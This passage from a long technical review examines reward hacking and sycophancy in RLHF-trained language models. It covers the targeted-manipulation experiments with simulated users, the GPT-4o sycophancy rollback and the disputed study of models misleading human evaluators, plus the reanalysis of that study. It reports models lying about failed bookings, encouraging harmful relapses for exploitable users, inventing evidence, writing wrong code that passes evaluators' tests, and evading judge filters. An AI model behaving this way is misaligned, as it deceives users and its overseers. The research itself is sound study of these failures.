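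Ackermann and colleagues nevertheless argue that resets can reduce reward hacking, because they found that resets lead training toward policies whose reward changes little when the parameters change slightly. Reward models tend to be more accurate for such policies. Their own method directly penalizes the size of the gradient, and it outperformed the KL penalty in several experiments with small models. They do not show that it avoids wrong answers that score well across a wide range of similar outputs. A blind spot that most raters share could easily produce such a reward, since any plausible reference would earn it.

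Papers report the divergence less often than the coefficient. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a paper on reducing sycophancy, plots the divergence during three versions of a GRPO run. In the simplest version, the divergence climbed steadily until the reward collapsed and the answers became extremely short. The other two versions, which prevented very short answers, gained reward while the divergence stayed close to zero. A low measured divergence is therefore not evidence that training had no effect.

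These pipelines apply most of their reported optimization to rewards that don't come directly from people. That should weaken the pressure to exploit raters' blind spots, compared with a pipeline that trains against a preference model at every step. DeepSeek-R1's 400 steps are the clearest example, but they are still a sizable run, and earlier training had already made the model more capable. DeepSeek-V3.2 trains on reasoning, agent tasks and human alignment in one stage, so we can't tell from its total of thousands of steps how much optimization went into answers that evaluators can't easily check.

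### Early stopping and fresh labels

Stopping early works only if the developer can see when quality starts to fall. In the 2022 experiment, the gold model's scores showed this. A developer who relies on human ratings would see the decline if the policy had drifted into text that people dislike. But if the policy is adding fabricated citations that raters miss, their ratings may keep rising while true quality falls, and the developer won't know to stop.

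Developers can also collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If a developer divides a run into k equal parts and retrains the reward model before each, the gold score becomes

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d + b · ln k)

Using four rounds instead of one raises the gain at a given distance d by about 1.39 · b · d. Taken literally, the formula also moves the peak to four times the distance and makes it four times as high. It assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up. The peak can't keep rising indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the number of rounds, k, is large enough.

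The formula also assumes that the new labels come from the gold standard. New labels from human raters correct the reward model where it disagrees with the raters, but a rater who couldn't check a citation in the first round usually can't check it in later rounds either. Researchers disagree about whether new labels are enough. The labels are also expensive, and DeepSeek cites the resources needed for retraining as another reason to avoid learned reward models for reasoning.

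### What closed developers do not publish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the KL coefficients, the final divergence from the reference model, or the number of reinforcement learning steps for their current flagship models. They also do not disclose how those steps divide between human preferences, AI judges and automatic tests, how often they collect fresh labels, or at what point they stop a run.

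Open models are an uncertain guide to how closed models are trained. *DeepSeek-V3.2* argues that open models lag behind closed ones partly because their developers use too little compute for post-training. If so, the strongest closed models would undergo more optimization than the figures above suggest. But DeepSeek does not report how much compute its competitors use, and the extra compute could go almost entirely into mathematics and code.

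Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap by testing the finished models, because closed developers don't generally release the earlier checkpoints needed for comparison.

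## User ratings, and models that can tell whom they are answering

When a ChatGPT user clicks thumbs up, the evaluator is the person who asked the question. The model's input contains everything that person has written in the conversation, and it may also contain facts about them that the product saved from earlier chats. This text often indicates whether someone wants correction or reassurance. A model trained on these ratings can therefore learn to behave one way with people who are easily pleased and another way with everyone else, which it can't do with anonymous annotators.

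A paid annotator follows the developer's instructions and has little to gain from a flattering answer, whereas a user may want to hear that a plan is sound. Users also rate advice before they find out whether it was any good. Developers still have strong reasons to use these ratings, which cost nothing, arrive in huge numbers and measure whether customers are satisfied.

### An experiment with simulated users

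Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chat models on simulated feedback of this kind. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already gone through safety training. Users usually rate one answer at a time, so there is no second answer to compare it with. The researchers therefore used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. Let

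s = ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

measure how much more likely training has made answer y, and let z be the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. (In practice KTO uses a rough estimate of z.) Training then increases σ(β(s − z)) for answers that users liked and σ(β(z − s)) for answers they disliked. Liked answers become more likely and disliked ones less likely, relative to how far the policy has moved in general. Because σ levels off at both ends, an answer that is already far on the right side has little further effect.

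A second language model played the users and rated each answer from their point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. In each round the researchers simulated thousands of conversations, labeled the top sixteenth as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and updated the chat model with KTO. They then used the updated model in the next round. They repeated this in four kinds of situation until the ratings stopped rising.

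| Environment | Situation | Behavior that training produced | Average rating before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user wants to do something harmful, such as returning to a drug | Encouragement | 4.3 → 8.6 |
| Booking-assistance | A booking fails, and the user can't see the error message | Claims that the booking succeeded | 2.9 → 8.3 |
| Action-advice | A user is unsure about trying something harmful | Leaving out the risks and nudging the user to go ahead | 8.4 → 9.5 |
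| Political-questions | A user's wording reveals a political view | Strong agreement, even with extreme views | 6.8 → 9.6 |

The original model was almost entirely harmless, except in some action-advice cases. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. It also spread to situations outside the training data. A model trained only on action-advice consistently lied about bookings when the researchers tested it on booking-assistance, where its average rating was 7.7.

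In the failed bookings, the model exploits a blind spot that every user shares, since nobody in the simulation can see the error message. This resembles the hidden installation errors in Lang and colleagues' example, and the model can exploit the blind spot without knowing anything about the user. Therapy-talk is different because real people vary in whether they would welcome encouragement to relapse.

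### When only 2% of users are exploitable

Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave good ratings only when the model endorsed the harmful plan, while the others preferred answers that were kind but set limits. The model's input included a memory entry listing each user's character traits, which differed between the groups. For example, gameable users were described as trusting the chatbot's advice without question, and the others as making their own decisions.

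Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful plans with them and to behave appropriately with the rest. In one example, it answered two versions of a restaurant owner who had been shouting at his staff and his wife. Both had the same history and sent the same message, and only their character traits differed. The model praised one for recognizing the problem and offered to help him explore its causes. It told the other that his staff and family were to blame and that he should shout more.

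The average ratings show the difference between this outcome and a general decline in behavior.

| Model | Rating from exploitable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with exploitable users only | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2% exploitable users | 6.5 | 7.1 |

Training on exploitable users alone produced a model that the other users strongly disliked. Training on the mixture raised ratings from both groups, but ratings from exploitable users rose only about half as much as they could have, so the targeting was incomplete by this measure.

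A developer who tracked average satisfaction would have seen a real improvement. With 2% exploitable users, the average rating rises by about 0.39 points. Roughly nine tenths of that increase comes from the other 98%, whom the model now serves slightly better. The rest comes from the exploitable users, who give higher ratings in response to behavior that harms them.

### How clear the sign has to be

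A memory entry that describes someone as gullible is an unusually helpful cue, so the researchers tried others. In one version, exploitable users liked red and the rest liked blue. The model learned the harmful behavior faster than with the gullibility cue, perhaps because safety training makes a model more careful with users identified as vulnerable. In a second version, the two groups' opening messages differed only subtly. In a third, the opening messages were identical, so only later replies distinguished the groups. In these last two versions, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with others.

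Half of the users in these follow-up experiments were exploitable, and this matters more when the cue is weak. The ratings above give a rough idea of how much. Compared with the original model, the model trained only on exploitable users gained 4.3 points from them and lost 5.4 points from everyone else. If q is the probability that a given user is exploitable, then behaving harmfully pays on average only when

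4.3 · q > 5.4 · (1 − q), or q > 0.56

When half of all users are exploitable, a cue passes this threshold if it is only 1.25 times as common among them as among other users, but when 2% are exploitable, it has to be about 60 times as common. An explicit note in memory can be that informative, but a slightly hopeful tone in someone's first message probably isn't. Williams and colleagues didn't test the weaker cues at 2%, so their two findings together don't show that faint hints are enough to identify a small minority.

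Once the cue is clear, the size of the minority matters much less. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is calculated separately for each prompt, so its answer to a prompt doesn't depend on what share of users send that prompt. The blog post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which has the same title as the paper, argues that the absolute number of examples matters more than their share, because a model needs only enough data to learn the pattern. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, so a 2% minority would be ten million people.

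### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues expected simple precautions to prevent most of the harm. They first added examples from two public safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, to every round of training. This reduced harmful behavior only slightly, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

They also had GPT-4o-mini check each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. For this check they tried a general instruction, a list of written principles and a five-point harm scale, and in one variant they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version solved the problem, for two reasons.

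In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge flagged most of the harmful answers, yet the model still learned to produce them. Removing the worst answers doesn't change which of the remaining answers users prefer. If mildly indulgent answers get past the judge and earn better ratings than firm ones, training still pushes toward indulgence, and the next round's answers are more extreme. In therapy-talk, the judge eventually rejected almost every conversation.

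In booking-assistance, the judge caught the model's false claims that bookings had succeeded. The model stopped making them and began to talk users out of booking, which the judge missed. When one user who wanted a film festival pass had mentioned worries about reading subtitles, the model suggested trying a shorter film first. The judge missed this even though it could see the failed booking and had explicit instructions that concealing errors was deceptive. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll's talk on the study, likens this to whack-a-mole, with each detector leaving behind a subtler form of manipulation. A simpler description also fits, which is that the filter removed one rewarded behavior and training increased the next most rewarded one, much as a length penalty increased confidence in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

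Standard benchmarks showed little sign of the problem. The researchers ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, and higher scores are worse on all three. The first sycophancy test measures how much a user's hint changes the accuracy of the model's answers. The second measures how much the model's feedback on a piece of work depends on what the user says about it. The toxicity test measures the share of prompts that produce at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts.

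| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Two of the three scores got noticeably worse when all users were exploitable. When 2% of users were exploitable, the model scored about the same as the original. The model trained on safety data looked the safest, but it still encouraged harmful plans in the language of therapy.

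The benchmark prompts contain no memory entry about a trusting user, so they never trigger the behavior. A reader of the blog post asked whether the tests would reveal the harm if they included such an entry, and one of the researchers guessed that they would. A developer could easily run that test, but only after working out which of the many details in users' memory entries the model had learned to respond to.

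### What the simulation leaves open

The study shows that training can teach a model that rarely misbehaves to detect and exploit a difference between users. It can't show how large such differences are among real people, because the researchers wrote them into the simulation. They instructed the simulated exploitable users to reward only validation. In booking-assistance every booking failed, and in action-advice the harmful choice always turned out to be enjoyable. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these features are unrealistic and argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users give such feedback.

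Two choices in the experiment also made exploitation easier to learn. The simulated feedback was cleaner than real clicks, because the researchers ranked conversations by a precise numerical rating and used only the extremes, whereas real users click rarely and for many reasons. The training had no second reward for accuracy or good judgment, which a commercial pipeline would include.

The effect of model size is harder to interpret. The same harms appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all far smaller than current commercial systems. A more capable model may read people better, but it may also start with stronger safety training. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm.

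When asked to write out its reasoning before answering, a trained model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and only occasionally described taking advantage of a weakness. The training had not included written reasoning, so these justifications were a side effect. Written reasoning doesn't reliably show how a model reaches its answer, but a developer who searched it for admissions of manipulation would have missed most of the harmful advice.

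Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to target, because the model generally knows nothing about them. They make an exception for annotators who hold the conversations themselves, since what they write reveals something about them. Anonymity also wouldn't help with the failed bookings, because an annotator who couldn't see the error message would be fooled as easily as a customer.

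### The GPT-4o update

Williams and Carroll released the first version of their study in November 2024. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update was trained partly on real users' clicks. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that this behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) that night and began restoring the previous model on Monday.

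The update combined several changes, including a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, new uses of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in reward weights can turn pressure against flattery into pressure toward it. Suppose the primary reward takes one point off a flattering answer and the user reward adds two. With weights of 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.2 on the user reward, flattery loses 0.4 points overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it gains 0.2 points. With β at 0.1, the first mixture would reduce flattery from 5% of answers to 0.1%, while the second would raise it to 28%. These numbers are only illustrative, because OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

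Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users, people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the evaluations and A/B tests, and later called this the wrong decision. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which relays New York Times reporting, an internal team had specifically warned about sycophancy in a planned update, but management overrode the warning because it prioritized engagement.

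It's unclear how much of the behavior came from training. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have extracted the system prompt, which supposedly told the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone. OpenAI didn't mention such an instruction when it explained the causes, but it said that changing the system prompt mitigated much of the harm. The change could have worked either by removing an instruction that caused the sycophancy or by suppressing a habit acquired in training.

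### Whether the pressure was targeted

The update met both conditions for a model to learn to tailor its answers to each evaluator. The reward differed between users, and the conversation and memory could reveal something about who was judging. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

Still, most of what OpenAI disclosed points to diffuse pressure. The behavior was noticeable enough that the company acted within three days of starting the rollout, and some of the expert testers had felt that something was wrong. A model that flattered only those who would reward it should have behaved normally with testers who were looking for faults. The Williams team's 2% model behaved normally with most users and would probably have passed such a check.

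The answers did depend on the user, since angry users got support for their anger and doubtful users for their doubts. But a model that always agreed with whatever feeling the user expressed would produce the same pattern without estimating how that user would rate the answer.

OpenAI could use its own records to test whether the update made the model more sycophantic toward some users than others. It could sort users into two groups by how they had rated corrections before the update, then have outside judges compare the old and new models' answers to matched prompts from each group. If the odds of a sycophantic answer rose equally in both groups, the pressure toward sycophancy was general rather than targeted. OpenAI's two accounts give no such breakdown, so the update could have had a targeted effect as well as a general one.

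The update may also have increased flattery more in some situations than in others. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users can tell at once whether an answer is pleasant, but may need weeks to learn that it encouraged a bad decision. If flattery increased most where the consequences came late, the update exploited a blind spot that nearly all users have when they rate an answer. OpenAI published nothing that would distinguish this from a general increase in flattery.

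Reporters later described a longer history of training on user preferences. In *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (2025), a Wall Street Journal article, people involved in the training said that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. The company called this LUPO internally, short for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users loved them, and engineers kept using the signals despite warnings from some staff. The small gains on those tests don't prove that the model merely became more ingratiating, because an assistant can become more useful in conversation without getting better at science.

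### A personality reward that spread

A more recent case at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to confine a learned behavior to one group of users. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to the training for "Nerdy", an optional personality with playful instructions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for this personality favored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem.

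Responses given under the Nerdy instructions made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, making mentions nearly 80 times as frequent per response as elsewhere. During training, however, OpenAI found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. For something this rare, that means the odds also grew roughly equally, so by the test for targeting the pressure was diffuse, even though OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions. The large difference between conditions may therefore come more from the playful instructions than from selective training, although in the finished model alone it looks like a habit aimed at a small group who had asked for it.

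Model-written text probably helped the habit spread. OpenAI reused some answers from reinforcement learning as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, telling the model to avoid mentioning the creatures.

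In the therapy-talk experiment, by contrast, the harmful behavior stayed with the exploitable users, probably because the other users penalized it heavily. Stray mentions of goblins outside the Nerdy personality may have lowered the model's reward little or not at all, so training did less to remove them. If this is right, user feedback teaches a model to target particular users mainly when people disagree sharply about an answer, and a habit that one group likes and the rest don't mind will tend to spread to everyone.

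### Changes in how developers use ratings

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. This should help with errors that users eventually discover, such as a booking that never existed, but not with flattering answers that they go on believing. OpenAI also promised to treat problems with personality or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

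OpenAI remained interested in user ratings. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote a memo in late 2025 calling for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI had also responded to the sycophancy problem by offering more personalization, which lets people choose the behavior they want but gives the model more information about who is rating it. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models given memories extracted from earlier chats were sycophantic more often than models given the chat history itself, 2.38 times as often on a set of science questions and 1.55 times as often on moral ones. The study tested finished models, so it doesn't show that training on user feedback caused the difference.

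Developers can also learn from users' conversations without having the users rate the replies. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language account of an investigation by the American outlet 404 Media, describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and critique the replies. According to their training materials, they should discourage excessive flattery. The model can still infer what the user is like, but the reward comes from someone else, who has less reason to enjoy the flattery. But the contractors may misjudge what a stranger needs, and like users, they can miss false claims they can't check.

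OpenAI reports that these and other efforts have worked. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites the company's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor. It also cites research by the nonprofit AI lab Transluce that found a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, less likely to reinforce possible delusions. These results are good evidence that general sycophancy has fallen, but changes that affect only a small group of users barely alter an average. If 2% of users began to get sycophantic answers 10% of the time instead of 5%, the overall rate would rise by only a tenth of a percentage point.

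## The disputed experiment on RLHF and misled evaluators

Experiments with simulated users can show that training is able to exploit a weakness, but not that real people have it. Wen and colleagues used real people in a 2025 paper at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They trained small language models with RLHF and paid evaluators to judge the models' answers before and after training. The trained models were hardly more likely to be right, yet the evaluators accepted far more of their wrong answers.

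In December of that year, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training code may account for much of the result. They dispute whether the experiment shows how strong the incentive to mislead is when ordinary annotators supply the feedback. They don't deny that training on human feedback creates this incentive, and Carroll had co-written the study of simulated users.

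### Two tasks and three rewards

The experiment needed tasks with a known true reward. One was QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens, many of them stories. Wen and colleagues kept two answer options for each question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick an option and argue for it. The other was APPS, a set of hard programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

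The reading model was Llama-2-7B, which first learned to imitate 531 examples of answers with arguments. The programming model was Deepseek-Coder-7B, which first learned to imitate 2,148 reference programs. Both then went through PPO, against one of three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model, trained on 8,525 human judgments of arguments about the same kind of question. The judges, from an earlier study of debate, had no time limit.
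- Also for reading, a general reward model, trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- For programming, a reward of 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the most programs from the starting model could pass.

The programming reward imitated how people check code. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the two-test reward, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators, but only 0.49 with actual correctness. The evaluators' approval therefore depended more on whether a program handled easy cases than on whether it was right.

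### What happened to the evaluators' judgment

Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers. They were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and they had the passage and three minutes per answer. At 250 words a minute, they could read about a fifth of a typical passage in that time. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

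| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false-positive rates in the last column cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise. There were about 100 such questions per setting, based on the paper's description of its sampling. That gives each rise a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain rises of 18 to 24 points. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people.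 The evaluators also didn't try less hard. They used the full three minutes on both models' answers to the reading questions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

The published averages also show roughly where the new errors fell. An evaluator can err by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. Approval equals correctness plus false acceptances minus false rejections, and the error rate is the sum of the two. If correctness had not changed at all, then

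change in false acceptances = (change in error rate + change in approval) / 2

As a share of all answers, false acceptances rose by about 14 points in programming, 8 with the general reward model and 11 with the task-specific one. False rejections stayed level in programming, fell by about one point with the general reward model and rose by about five with the task-specific one. If training had simply made every answer more persuasive, right answers should have gained approval too, but they gained little or lost some. This hints that training did more to make wrong answers persuasive than right ones, but the evidence is weak because correctness changed slightly and the averages come from a reweighted sample.

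As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which credited only correct answers and fully correct programs, and tested people on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than in the main runs. So whether reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing depends on what it rewards. On the reading task, though, part of the difference arose because the true reward didn't score the arguments. They stayed unconvincing, and many evaluators answered that they were unsure, which the study counted as a rejection.

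### How wrong answers became convincing

The paper uses evaluators' explanations of their verdicts to describe how training changed the model's arguments. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the starting model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained model's tended to fit its answer. In one case the trained model made up statistics about the economics of open-access publishing, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained model also kept to one side, where the starting model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, and it made fewer glaring logical errors. It sometimes quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and checking a quotation against the text doesn't reveal that the answer is wrong.

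In programming, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five, although training had never used those tests. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators gave up reading the code and relied on tests. They contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

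Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had been nearly perfect at spotting bad code from a model that researchers had trained to sabotage its work, but theirs did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model. One possible reason is that the sabotaging model had learned a distinct bad behavior, whereas a model that lacks the right answer may have no internal sign of deceit for a probe to find.

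### What the training code left out

Chandna and colleagues found the problems while preparing a follow-up study with AI feedback in place of human feedback. They first reran the reading experiment with the general reward model and reproduced its training curves, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The original team had not known that the checkpoint they released from before reinforcement learning already answered B 88.5% of the time.

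The code cut every passage to 482 tokens before the policy received it, less than a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can take 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but not this much. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each shortened passage still contained enough to settle the question, and it answered no for roughly 86 to 88% of them. GPT-4o was a fairly reliable judge, since it picked the correct option more than 90% of the time when given the full passages. A policy that answered correctly whenever the shortened passage was sufficient and guessed otherwise would be right only about 56% of the time, so RLHF had almost no room to improve correctness on this task.

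The two reward models also didn't receive the passage. Each scored the policy's choice and argument using only the question and the two options. Without the passage, a reward model can't distinguish an accurate quotation from an invented one, and can reward only what tends to accompany a correct answer, such as a coherent argument with specific evidence. Because the policy couldn't find the answer and the reward models couldn't recognize it, training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

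The omission affects how the result fits the two gaps, one between training reward and human reward and the other between human reward and true reward. The people who produced the task-specific labels had more information than the reward model, including a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine, so the reward model's blind spots were mostly not inherited from them. The reading experiment is best understood as a test of whether arguments optimized against a reward model with these blind spots also fool people who have the text but little time, and it found that they do. This result is informative about people, but less so about how often ordinary pipelines create such a reward model.

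Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper never mentions these features. That is slightly too strong, because a table in its appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so a reader could easily have taken the list for shorthand. The main text calls the pipeline standard and doesn't mention cutting the passages.

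### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepts far longer inputs. They had the policy reason before it answered instead of answering first and justifying the choice afterwards. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions to resemble those in the earlier debate study.

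Reward and accuracy now rose together, and the policy stopped favoring one letter. Accuracy rose from 49% before PPO to 72% after it, whereas in the original setup it went from roughly 52% to 50%. The new rise multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. If every question were alike, a reward gap of at most β between right and wrong answers would produce that change under the formula for the best possible policy, so a modest reward for being right was enough once the policy had the means to earn it.

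In a further run with the new model and instructions, the policy again received the shortened passages and the reward model received no passage. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as one would expect. But the reward hacking did not return, in that reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

| Setup on the reading task | Passage available in training | Accuracy | Reward rises while accuracy falls? |
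|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup, reproduced | First 482 tokens for the policy, none for the reward model | About 50% after PPO | Yes |
| New model and instructions | The same | Close to chance | No |
| New model and instructions | Full passage for both | 49% → 72% | No |

### How much the reanalysis settles

The result in the middle row is hard for either side to explain. Chandna and colleagues say the missing text caused all of the reward hacking in the original simulation. If so, removing the text again should have brought the reward hacking back, and it didn't. The missing text explains why accuracy couldn't rise, but something else in the new setup must have stopped it from falling.

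They did not test whether the newer model or the new instructions made the difference. They argue that the original finding is fragile in either case, since it disappears with a slightly newer model or a slightly more realistic prompt. That is a fair point against treating the finding as a general law of RLHF, but the change to the prompt may have been larger than it sounds. The new instructions told the reward model to distrust quotations that a string search had failed to find in the passage. A reward model with that information can penalize an invented quotation without receiving the passage, so the middle row may not have fully restored the original blindness. The new model also required a different learning rate and KL penalty, either of which could affect how far the policy drifted.

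The definition of reward hacking matters too. The main harm in the original study was that people accepted more wrong answers, not that accuracy fell slightly. A policy whose accuracy stays at 50% while its arguments become more convincing would pass the critics' test and still mislead people. No evaluator judged the new models' answers, so nobody knows whether their wrong answers became easier or harder to believe.

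Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), including Fluri, argue in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* that a claim about an effect on people, such as misleading them, typically needs validation with people. They also argue that a claim about the cause of such an effect needs interventions and tests of rival explanations. By this standard, the original study has better evidence that its trained models misled people, and the reanalysis has better evidence about why.

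It also includes few experiments, covering only one of the three settings. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and the team had the computing power for only one run at a time. Reinforcement learning results can vary a good deal between runs. The jump from 49% to 72% is probably too large to be due to chance, but the absence of a slight decline in the middle row is much weaker evidence. The task-specific reward model had the same blind spot as the general one, so the same criticism very likely applies to it, though this has not been tested.

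### The programming result

The objections are weaker against the programming experiment. Its code limited both problem descriptions and programs to 384 tokens, which truncated roughly a third of the descriptions. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limits may have favored dense programs that were short enough to fit, or complicated ones that guarded against requirements the policy couldn't read. Either kind would be harder for people to follow. They did not run a corrected version of this experiment, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

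They are probably right to be cautious, because a length limit could explain the loss of readability but hardly explains wrong programs that pass every test an evaluator writes. The reward explains those programs, since evaluators wrote a few simple tests and training rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. The original team could check the effect of the cut descriptions without further training by comparing false-positive rates between problems that fit within the limit and problems that didn't.

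The programming result has a different weakness. "Misleading" may be too strong a word for some of the programs, since one that handles easy inputs and fails on hard ones is partly right. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%, yet evaluators caught the fault only in the starting model's. In two other examples, the trained model's program passed more of the full tests than the starting model's (26.8% against none, and 44.7% against 34.2%). Both programs were still wrong, but they fooled people partly because they worked more often. The paper doesn't report how many of the accepted programs were better than the starting model's and how many were worse.

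Wen and colleagues also built the evaluators' blind spot into the reward themselves. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they measured how people test code and wrote a reward to match. The experiment shows what happens when a reward shares the evaluators' habits, but not how closely a learned reward model would have reproduced those habits.

### The reply

The version of the reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on December 1, 2025, includes a response from Wen's team. They describe their work as a model organism, a system that researchers build with a known flaw to study its effects. They say they designed the flaws in the reward but not the deception of people, because they never asked for it through a prompt, training example or reward. They argue that using an exploitable reward does not by itself amount to deliberately eliciting bad behavior, and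 that intention is a matter of degree.

They defend the experiment's realism by arguing that popular reinforcement learning software often cuts long inputs short, and that many companies lack the computing power of the leading developers. They also defend withholding the passage from the task-specific reward model as a way to imitate evaluators who don't have time to check a long source.

The second defense has some merit, since evaluators with limited time do miss claims buried in long documents. But a hurried evaluator who has the text can still search it for a quotation, and even occasional checks can change what training favors. In the earlier citation example, catching two fabrications in ten was enough to cancel the incentive to fabricate, but a reward model without the passage catches none. Treating an evaluator with little time as one without the text can therefore turn a weak or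 negative incentive to fabricate into a strong positive one.

The argument from common practice is weaker. Software may cut inputs by default, but a developer who noticed that nearly nine in ten questions had become unanswerable would presumably fix the problem before training. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the paper's framing as a study of misleading behavior arising from standard practice, in contrast to earlier work with deliberately flawed rewards. "Model organism" is a fairer description, but it supports a narrower claim.

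### Later work

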